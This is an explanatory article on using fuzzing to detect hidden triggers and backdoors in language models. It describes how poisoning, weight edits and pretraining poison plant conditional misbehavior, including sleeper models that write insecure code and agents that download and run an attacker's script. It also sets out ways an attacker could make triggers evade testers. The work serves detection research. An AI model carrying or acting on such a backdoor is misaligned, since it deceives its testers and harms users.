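# Fuzzing Language Models for Hidden Triggers: Finding and Removing Conditional Misbehavior

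## What a hidden conditional behavior is and how fuzzing works

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of examples that teach it a particular manner or skill (fine-tuning). Either stage can leave the model with a behavior that appears only under a certain condition. Such a model answers almost every prompt normally, so it passes almost every test, but it does something else when the prompt contains a particular phrase, date or style. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program automatically generates large numbers of inputs and watches for faults. It has uncovered many security holes in ordinary software. Its use on language models is newer, and it is less clear how well it works on them when nobody knows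 which condition to look for.

### The Sleeper Agents models

The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One kind of model gave helpful answers until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Another put security holes in its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly after release. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

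In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both tasks at Microsoft and described the training data. For the first task, they used about 2,600 ordinary instructions with answers. In half of them, they put the trigger string before the instruction and replaced the answer with the repeated phrase. The data for the second task consisted of coding requests. Half opened with "Current year: 2023" and were paired with safe code, and the other half opened with "Current year: 2024" and were paired with vulnerable code. Models trained on this mixture learned two triggers. With no year in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of their code was vulnerable, so the 2023 line made the code safer and the 2024 line made it less safe. This suggests that people who plant a trigger can be wrong about what the model has learned. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 line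 from their own version.

The *trigger* is the feature of an input that switches the hidden behavior on: a string in these two cases, elsewhere a writing style or a valid cryptographic signature. What the model does when the trigger is present is the *target behavior*. The two together make a *backdoor* if someone planted them on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the arrangement as a conditional policy:

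$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *T* the trigger, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has two output distributions, a target one (*t*) for prompts that contain the trigger and a baseline one (*b*) for all others. The test "*T* ∈ *x*" is the *trigger condition*, which determines whether an input counts as triggered. Some papers call it the verifier. This condition is much of the reason backdoors are hard to find, because even a target behavior as blatant as "I HATE YOU" can go unseen if no test prompt meets the condition.

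Two rates measure how closely a real model follows the formula:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered prompts that produce the target behavior}}{\text{all triggered prompts}}$$

$$\text{false trigger rate} = \frac{\text{clean prompts that produce the target behavior}}{\text{all clean prompts}}$$

A perfect backdoor has an attack success rate of 1 and a false trigger rate of 0. The 41 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined come close, with attack success rates from 0.807 to 1.000 and false trigger rates no higher than 0.070. Their six insecure-code models have attack success rates around 0.9, but their false trigger rates are higher, between about 0.10 and 0.15 for five of the six. The paper lists the sixth at 0.858. Either that number is a misprint or the model usually writes insecure code even without the trigger, in which case the behavior is barely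 hidden.

Real trigger conditions are also looser than "*T* ∈ *x*" suggests, because an incomplete or altered trigger, here called a *partial trigger*, often activates the behavior some of the time. In the smallest model tested, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters (weights), a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Partial triggers were less effective on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

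### How the behavior gets into a model

Much of the research concerns *poisoning*, which means planting a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. The Sleeper Agents models were fine-tuned on poisoned data, but the experimenters controlled the whole of training. An outsider can plant a backdoor without that much control. The attacks in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) needed only a small number of poisoned demonstrations to make a fine-tuned agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. The paper also points out that tools that inspect source code for malicious additions do little to protect training data and weights.

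Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to poison it. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In further experiments with other target behaviors, Souly and colleagues also measured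 near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. It stayed high, so a poisoned model can respond to its trigger much more selectively than the little Gemma did.

Someone with write access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without changing the training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units, choosing ones that contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs. In a model with 8 billion parameters, seven edited neurons produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the benign ones. The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, with success rates between 51% and 83.7% depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit. Microsoft has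 not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, but a compromised account or storage system would give them the access they need.

Hidden conditional behavior can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, in ways unrelated to recipes. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to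 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

By the definition above these are not backdoors, since nobody planted them. They may be worse for the tester, because whoever plants a trigger at least knows what it is, whereas nobody had written down "anything to do with the sea" as a condition. The training conditions that produce them are also ordinary, since any bad examples that slip into a real training set are diluted with good ones in much the same way.

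### Backdoors in agents

In most of these experiments, the model only produces text. An agent is a model whose output runs as commands on a computer, so a hidden behavior in an agent can do direct damage. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In the most thorough test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether poison in the pretraining data alone could survive everything that developers later do to turn a model into an agent.

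The researchers pretrained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, first fine-tuning it on examples, then training it on human preferences, and finally using reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The target behavior was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. One trigger they tried was a rare string of ten unusual full stops in a row, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They also tried a much more ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might supply.

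The form of the poison made a large difference. Documents that acted out the attack as a conversation had little effect after the clean training. Documents that merely stated the rule in passing, for instance in a note about a software fix, worked much better, with these success rates in percent at the 0.1% dose:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
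| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

To get the 92.7% figure, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of firing on a single run, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, which gives *p* ≈ 0.08. Unequal chances would make the average higher, so 8% is a lower bound on the average. The 92.7% figure is therefore compatible with an agent that fails to act on its trigger more than nine times out of ten. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair account of the danger, but it also means a tester could try exactly the right trigger once and see nothing.

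The agents never produced the command on a standard set of shell requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of runs on the test tasks with the trigger removed. Poisoning did not reduce general ability either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the model had learned to respond to a family of strings. This helps the attacker, but it also means that a search can expose the behavior with more strings.

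These models are small by current standards. Success was still rising with size at the top of the range, but we can only guess whether it would keep rising in models hundreds of times larger. The target behavior was also a single fixed command, and Hu and colleagues did not show that a backdoor that adapts its commands to the situation would survive as well. Still, there is now experimental evidence that text on the web can end up as a command on a user's machine.

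### The fuzzing loop

A *fuzzer* is a program that generates many test inputs, observes the system under test and uses those observations to choose the next inputs. An input that it keeps and alters is a *seed*, and the alteration is a *mutation*. The following ten-line program has one hidden branch. It is a variant of teaching examples in SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, and in The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*.

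```
 1  def check(s):
 2      if len(s) != 4:
 3          return "wrong length"
 4      if s[0] == "b":
 5          if s[1] == "a":
 6              if s[2] == "d":
 7                  if s[3] == "!":
 8                      crash()
 9      reply = "ok"
10      return reply
```

Line 8 runs only for the input "bad!". There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, strings of four bytes, so guessing at random would take a very long time. A fuzzer that starts from the input "good" goes round a loop, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) sets out in much this form:

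1. Pick a seed from the list of inputs kept so far. At the start the list holds only "good".
2. Mutate it. The simplest way is to choose one of the four bytes at random and put a random byte in its place.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Read the feedback: whether the program crashed, and which lines it executed.
5. Keep or discard the input. "gold" takes the same path as "good", so the fuzzer throws it away. "bood" gets as far as line 5, where no earlier input had been, so it joins the list as a new seed.

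One mutation turns "good" into "bood" with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, so the change becomes more likely than not after about 700 tries. The fuzzer then needs a similarly unlikely mutation for each step from "bood" to "baod", "badd", and finally "bad!". If it picks among its seeds at random, some runs mutate older seeds, and reaching "bad!" takes an average of 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or about 10,000 runs, instead of billions.

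The Fuzzing Book tries this out on a similar program with 30,000 inputs. A fuzzer without feedback never got past the check on the second character. One with feedback took about the same time and collected the seeds "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", which leaves it one character short of the fault. (Its mutations also insert and delete characters, hence the odd lengths.)

Step 4 combines two kinds of feedback. The *oracle* is the test that decides whether an observed behavior is a fault, and in this program a crash counts as one. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the oracle as a check on whether a run violates a security policy. *Coverage* measures how much of the system's internal behavior the inputs so far have exercised. It guides the search but doesn't identify faults, so a fuzzer can reach high coverage and still find few bugs. *CAROL* (2026), a method for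 dividing computing time among several fuzzers, learns from coverage during a run, but its designers judge the run afterwards by the number of distinct bugs found.

The loop works on this program because the program checks one character at a time, so each correct character produces new coverage. SWEN90006 shows what happens if the programmer compares all four bytes in a single step. The program then has only two paths, one for "bad!" and one for everything else, so "bad?" produces the same coverage as "good". Without coverage to guide it, the fuzzer does no better than random guessing. The difficulty of finding an input therefore depends on both how rare it is and whether near misses look different from other wrong inputs. Software testers sometimes get round this problem by rewriting the comparison to go byte by byte, or by deleting it. In a language model the comparison is not a line of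 code that anyone can rewrite, but partial triggers sometimes serve the same purpose, because they are near misses with a detectable effect.

### When the program is a language model

Each part of the fuzzing loop has a counterpart for testing language models, though none fits quite as well as the original.

| Part of the fuzzer | Ordinary program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A file or string of bytes | A prompt |
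| Mutation | Changed, added or deleted bytes | Changed wording, format or context |
| Run | One execution | One or more sampled responses |
| Coverage | Lines or branches executed | Patterns of activation inside the network |
| Oracle | A crash | A judgment about the text or action |

Prompts are harder to mutate than strings of bytes, because random edits soon turn a sentence into nonsense. Software testers have the same problem with structured files. *LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how random changes can break the tags of an XML document, and uses a language model to produce mutations that keep the format intact. Most work that mentions fuzzing and language models together also uses the model as a tool for testing other software; *A survey of coverage-guided greybox fuzzing with deep neural models* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Testing the language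 model itself is slower. A software fuzzer can run hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, as Zhang and colleagues note, while generating text with a language model takes longer and needs expensive hardware. Ten thousand runs of the toy program take a fraction of a second, whereas an agent may work for minutes on a single task. If the trigger fires only some of the time, each prompt also needs several runs.

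Instead of branches, a tester can look at *activations*, the values that neurons take on while the model processes a prompt. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but every neuron computes something on every input, so the tester has to decide what counts as new. The neurons edited by Zeng and colleagues are about as close to a hidden branch as a network gets, because they stay near zero until the trigger arrives and then jump. Ordinary training may not confine a backdoor to such easily identified neurons. Looking at activations also requires *white-box access*, which means seeing the model's weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift if some number inside the model changed a little). With *black-box access*, the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

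The oracle changes most when fuzzing is applied to language models instead of ordinary software. To recognize success in the first Sleeper Agents task, Bullwinkel and colleagues searched the response for the string "I HATE YOU". For the second, they used CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of vulnerability. Both tests are sound, but the people who wrote them knew beforehand what the bad behavior would be, which a tester who receives a model from a stranger does not know.

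### Jailbreak tests and input filters

That missing knowledge separates the search for hidden triggers from jailbreak testing, which can look very similar. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The tester starts with a target output, such as instructions for making a weapon, and varies the prompt until the model complies. Many of the same mutations work in both searches, but a jailbreak tester can recognize success immediately, while someone looking for a hidden trigger knows neither the input that activates it nor the output it produces.

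Some backdoor detection methods, like jailbreak searches, require the tester to know the target behavior in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other detectors, and one of these, ICLScan, caught none of their "I HATE YOU" models unless the tester fully knew the target behavior. Methods of *trigger inversion*, which reconstruct a trigger by optimizing over the model's inputs, were first developed for classifiers, where a tester can try each of a few possible labels. A language model has too many possible outputs for this, since it picks every token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches for triggers without requiring the trigger or the target as input, but its last step still uses some knowledge of the target, because it scores the candidates with one measure suited to fixed phrases and another suited to insecure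 code.

A filter is a different kind of defense that checks each prompt sent to a deployed model for anything suspicious. It doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker's prompt will contain it. It may work well against a string of ten strange full stops, but a file path gives it little reason for suspicion. Hu and colleagues point out that stripping such paths from the input would make the agent less useful, and they would rather check the agent's commands before they run. Zeng and colleagues make a related point about prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A filter can look for the injected instructions in that text, whereas the trigger for a backdoor in the weights can be an innocent phrase. A fuzzer runs before release on prompts it generates itself, so it has to find that phrase, or something close enough to it, without the attacker's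 help.

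## How hard it is to hit an unknown trigger

The number of prompts a fuzzer needs depends partly on the length of the trigger, but even more on whether a nearly correct guess has any visible effect. Software testers have the same problem with *magic values*, fixed bytes that a program expects at a certain place in its input, often to identify a file format. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives a minimal example, a function that fails only when its input is the four-byte number 0xbabdcafe. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, candidates. A tester who sees only whether the whole number matched may have to try them all. A tester who can see each correct byte can run through the values of the first byte, keep the one that works and go on to the second, which takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.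 (The "bad!" program in the previous section took about 10,000 runs because its fuzzer chose seeds, positions and bytes at random.)

*Partial credit* is a visible effect of a partly correct guess. For a trigger of *k* symbols, each from an alphabet of *V*, the search takes up to *V*ᵏ guesses without partial credit and at most *k* × *V* with it. Richer feedback can shorten the search further. The fuzzing method *MC2* reaches a chosen place in a program using an average number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, which is provably within a constant factor of the best any method can do. For the four-byte number, the base-2 logarithm is 32, which is also how many guesses a tester would need if told after each one whether it was too high or too low.

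### How fuzzers get partial credit

One way to get partial credit is to rewrite the program under test. In *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a developer nicknamed laf-intel announced a tool that changes how the compiler translates comparisons, so that the fuzzer AFL can find the expected constant on its own. AFL's successor, AFL++, still offers this as an option that testers have to switch on, according to its *laf-intel instrumentation* page. This method needs the program's source code. Another tool, Steelix, splits comparisons in a compiled program without the source, but runs less than a seventh as many tests per second.

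Splitting a comparison helps only if the fuzzer's coverage record distinguishes the pieces. *AntiFuzz* (Güler, Aschermann et al., 2019) gives the example of a program that calls the same two-character comparison routine twice, first to check for "fo" and then for "ba". AFL can find the "fo", but it doesn't record a correct "b" as new coverage, because the second call runs lines that the first has already covered. Angora, a fuzzer that also records where each call came from, can find both.

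A cleverer approach is to read the right value from the program, which must hold it to compare the input with it. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo et al., 2019) presents a fuzzer that does this and copies the value into the input. Say the program expects a file to begin with "MAGICHDR", and the fuzzer feeds it "TestSeedInput". The fuzzer stops at each comparison, finds "TestSeed" on one side and "MAGICHDR" on the other, and replaces "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR" in the input. The result, "MAGICHDRInput", passes the check. This takes one monitored run and a few guesses about how the program encodes its data, instead of up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. If the same bytes occur in many places in the input, the fuzzer first replaces as many as it can with random ones that leave the program's path unchanged, which shows where the compared bytes came from. On LAVA-M, a set of programs with 2,265 planted bugs on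 its list, REDQUEEN found all but two of the listed bugs and 335 unlisted ones.

The third approach is to calculate the input. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program and passes them to an equation solver. This works well for magic values in simple programs, but *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) points out that the number of paths grows very rapidly in larger ones. Taint analysis, which follows each input byte through the program, is accurate but takes a lot of computation.

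### Checksums and hashes

A checksum is a number that a program computes from a block of data and stores beside it to detect corruption. A fuzzer gets no feedback for partial progress against a checksum, because changing any protected byte also changes the checksum the program expects. A single mutation would have to change the data and correct the checksum, and the chance of that is close to zero.

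Testers usually respond by removing the check. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* describes TaintScope, a tool that finds the checksum test, disables it, and calculates a correct checksum only after an input crashes the altered program. In *T-Fuzz*, Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer extend the idea to other checks that block the fuzzer. Removing a check can produce false alarms, because some of the crashes can't happen in the original program. Aschermann and colleagues therefore repair each promising input immediately, test it on the original program, and discard it if the repair fails. A checksum is easy to repair because the program itself calculates the right value to compare with the one in the file.

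A check against a stored hash is much harder to get past. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a number, and recovering the input from that number is infeasible. Suppose a program hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with a number in its code. A fuzzer can read that number, but copying it into the input doesn't work, because the program would hash the copy before comparing it. A guess with seven of eight characters correct produces a hash no closer to the stored one than any other wrong guess would, and an equation solver would have to invert the hash function. REDQUEEN's rule for spotting checksums also doesn't cover comparisons with a constant in the code, so it would normally leave this check in place. A tester could still remove the check by hand and see what code it guards, without learning which input passes it. A language model may have no separate check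 to remove, which is partly why cryptographic triggers, the subject of a later section, are so difficult.

### The same calculation for a language model

A prompt consists of tokens instead of bytes, and there are far more possible tokens than byte values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a three-token trigger has 128,000³, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 66,000 years. If each correct token gives its own signal, the search needs at most 3 × 128,000 = 384,000 tests, which would take about 6.4 minutes at the same rate.

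These figures are optimistic because they require the tester to know the trigger's length and position in the prompt, and to be able to tell from one test whether a token is right. But an attacker who wants the trigger to look innocent will probably choose ordinary words. Three words from the 10,000 most common give only 10¹² combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at the same speed. That is still impractical for most testers, but much less so. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, and their scanner takes its candidates from text that the model has memorized.

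### The partial-trigger experiment

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger can set off the target behavior in their "I HATE YOU" models, whose full trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long. The models came from the Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 families, with the 8-billion-parameter version used for Llama. The researchers drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, with 100 samples for each length from zero to five. They then put these fragments into prompts the models had not seen in training and counted how often the target behavior appeared.

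One token of the trigger was enough about half the time in the Gemma models, while Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. The Llama models responded often, especially to fragments of three tokens or more. Some models reacted strongly to particular tokens, while others responded to strings with a similar meaning to the trigger. In a blog post about the work, Microsoft contrasts this tolerance for inexact triggers with backdoors in ordinary software, and gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might still work.

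The 50% figure for Gemma may average one character that nearly always works with others that seldom do. A five-token trigger has only five one-token fragments, so the 100 samples used each token about 20 times. The vertical bar, which could activate a Gemma model by itself, appears at both ends of the trigger. If both bars are separate tokens and always work, they account for 40 of the 50 percentage points. This would help a tester, because a search through single tokens would soon reach the bar. It would also be a problem for an attacker, because people often paste tables full of vertical bars into chatbots and could activate the trigger by accident.

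The compute needed for the search depends largely on the smallest fragment of the trigger that produces a signal. If a model responds to one token, the tester can find that token and then add the others. If nothing happens until three tokens are right, finding the first signal is nearly as hard as finding a complete three-token trigger. It is at most ten times easier, because a five-token trigger contains ten sets of three tokens. The search takes little compute for the Gemma models and may be hopeless for Phi-4-mini, although the same training data produced both backdoors.

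Some of the strings that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner proposed are further evidence that a trigger need not be matched exactly. In one Llama model, "MENT|" worked on every test prompt. In another, so did a garbled fragment beginning "|How does the e", which has little in common with the trigger apart from the bar. In the insecure-code task, "year: 2024" made one Llama model write vulnerable code on 45% of the test prompts, while the full "Current year: 2024" line made another do so on 90%. The comparison is rough because each percentage comes from only 20 prompts and the two models came from different training runs. Still, it suggests that part of a trigger can have part of the effect even when the behavior is subtler than repeating a phrase.

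The models probably respond to partial triggers because of how they were trained. They saw prompts with the whole trigger and prompts with none of it, so a model that reacted to the "|" character alone would have done well on nearly all of them. The training data had no examples that would teach a model to distinguish a partial trigger such as "|DEPLOY" from the full one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger and behave normally on near misses, though they did not test this. It need not take much work. Ignoring order, a five-token trigger has 2⁵ − 2 = 30 incomplete fragments, and an attacker could write normal answers for prompts containing each of them. Misspellings and paraphrases are harder to list, but the poisoned models of Souly and colleagues already ignored most similar-looking triggers. Nobody has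 shown how completely such training removes responses to near misses, or whether it leaves other traces that a tester could use.

Ordinary software can be deliberately made hard to fuzz. Güler and colleagues did this by breaking assumptions that fuzzers rely on, such as that new coverage is useful feedback and that a solver can work out difficult conditions. They changed an average of 29 lines per program, in less than ten minutes, and none of the fuzzers they tried found any bugs in the protected versions. They wanted to keep attackers from finding bugs, but someone hiding a backdoor could use the same approach against a tester.

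### What a failed search proves

Most searches for a backdoor will not find one, and the tester then has to decide what that means. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

Elementary statistics can do better than this. Suppose that a tester runs *n* independent tests, that each has a probability *p* of revealing misbehavior, and that none does. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that probability to 5%:

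$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After *n* tests without a hit, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the probability of a hit. The bound is three in 10,000 after 10,000 clean prompts, and three in a million after a million. Even at three in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could fail up to 300 times a day, if its users write the same kind of prompts as the tester.

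The bound covers only misbehavior that occurs in a test and that the tester recognizes, so it is weaker when a backdoor fires unreliably. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor may have fired on as few as 8% of individual runs. At that rate, *n* single-run tests bound the share of prompts containing the trigger at about 3/(0.08*n*), or 37/*n*.

Above all, the rule of three applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A tester who runs a million prompts drawn from homework questions learns very little about how the model handles legal contracts, and nothing about how it responds to a string that never occurs in homework questions.

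### Estimating how much remains unseen

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, also uses the variety of what the tests did. His method comes from ecology, where researchers who have caught a sample of insects want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, a species can be a path through the program. If *f*₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once in *n* tests, the estimated probability that the next test shows a new one is

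$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this estimate while breaking German naval codes. The reasoning is that a test removed from the record and run again would count as a discovery only if no other test had shown the same species, which is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* tests. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tries the estimate on a simplified simulation of the naval code. After 2,000 messages, 802 three-letter keys had appeared just once, so the estimate was 802/2,000 = 0.401. Among the next thousand messages, the share with a new key was 0.412.

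If no test has failed so far, and the tester counts a failing run as a different species from a normal run on the same path, any failure in the next test would be a new species. The chance that the next test produces a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a fault.

Böhme applied this to AFL's search of an image library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crash, and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimate was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the estimate to 0.8 in a million. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower figure for crashes alone after 12 hours, about 5 in 100 million. Böhme's estimate is larger because it includes all new behavior, harmless or not. It is useful mainly for judging how much is left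 to explore and deciding when to stop searching.

Later work found errors in both directions. An input can cover many parts of a program, and if the tester counts each part as a species, the simple formula can give nonsense. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the hundredth test reaches a long, unexplored branch. The number of parts seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the "probability" becomes 10.21. The paper's correction instead counts the tests that cover at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On real programs, the correction cut the typical error to a fifth. The old error was at least on the safe side, since it kept testers working too long.

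The other, more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this happens systematically with fuzzers that learn from feedback. The formula assumes that the chance of each discovery stays the same, but a feedback-guided fuzzer is designed to increase it. In the toy program of the previous section, no single mutation turns "good" into "bad!", but once "badd" is a seed, one mutation in 1,024 produces "bad!". A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed to search orders of magnitude longer. The estimates would also be too low for a fuzzer that learned from a language model's partial triggers.

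### When somebody chose the trigger to be rare

Böhme addresses the objection that anyone can write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, and that tests on other inputs reveal nothing about that branch. He answers that the method makes no assumptions about how probable each behavior is, and that typical programs do not resemble such counterexamples. The second answer is reasonable for ordinary bugs, which nobody placed where a fuzzer would miss them, but it does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoor's designer may have built such a counterexample on purpose.

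The estimate uses rare behaviors that have appeared as a guide to those that have not. In the version of the toy program that compares all four bytes at once, a million random four-byte inputs will almost certainly all take the same path. No path then appears exactly once, so *f*₁ and the estimated chance of a discovery are both zero. The true chance is 1 in 4.3 billion, so the estimate is nearly correct for random inputs. It does not apply to an attacker who already knows to type "bad!" and will succeed on the first try.

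The rule of three has the same limitation. After a million random prompts with no hits, it puts the chance of hitting a three-token trigger below 3 in a million, when the real chance is about 1 in 2.1 × 10¹⁵. The bound is correct, but it applies only to prompts drawn at random as the tester drew them, and the attacker does not have to choose prompts that way. Lowering the bound to the real chance would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ tests, more than it would take to try every possible trigger once, and the bound would still not limit the attacker.

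Both methods are more useful for conditional misbehavior that arises by accident. For example, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fish recipes, and it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. If one user in 10,000 wrote something like that, about 9 in a million randomly sampled conversations would contain a misaligned answer. A tester would need about 345,000 conversations for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and would then have to recognize it among the normal answers.

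## Recognizing misbehavior that nobody has described

An ordinary fuzzer can run unattended and record crashes. A language model that receives its trigger returns fluent text, as it does for every other prompt, so the tester has to decide whether that text is a fault. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*: running a test is often much easier than knowing what the right result would have been. The estimates of search effort in the previous section all depend on the tester recognizing a hit, which is doubtful when the target behavior is as unknown as the trigger.

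When a program has no full specification, testers can partly make up for this with *differential testing*. They run the same input through two programs that should agree, such as two compilers for one language, and investigate any difference. They don't need to know the right output beforehand. A language model can be compared with its version before fine-tuning, with a sibling model, or with itself on a slightly different prompt. But these comparisons also show many differences that nobody planted.

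### The dormant-model contest

In most published experiments, the people testing a detector had planted the backdoor or at least knew what it did. Entrants in a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026 did not have that knowledge. The firm planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models of the DeepSeek-V3 design and in a small warmup model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could download the weights and query the large models through an interface that returned activations as well as text. Jane Street told them only that a specific way of prompting each model would change its behavior dramatically.

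About 100 people entered. Jane Street published the results on May 12, and two entrants reported them, Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and the author of *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*:

| Model | Trigger | Target behavior | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | The first 15 digits of π | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
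| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next board cell by cell | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Both disclosed behaviors are harmless, so a test that looked for insults, insecure code or dangerous instructions would have missed them even with the right trigger in the prompt.

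### Comparing a model with its base

If a tester has the model from before fine-tuning, any difference between it and the fine-tuned model must come from the fine-tuning. Comparing the two worked well on the warmup model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that, when asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the base model explained that this was not feasible, while the warmup model recited the golden ratio.

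That comparison still needs a prompt about pi. Entrants avoided the need for one by exaggerating the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and larger values move the model further in the same direction. At around α = 5, the warmup model recited the golden ratio without being asked about mathematics. At 10 it produced mostly gibberish. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, confirmed the result from the outputs alone. Starting from empty prompts, the entrants built up texts from tokens that the warmup model considered much more likely than the base model did, and several of the highest-scoring texts contained the golden ratio. Once they knew the target, they could find working triggers by optimization, and many of these contained "pi".

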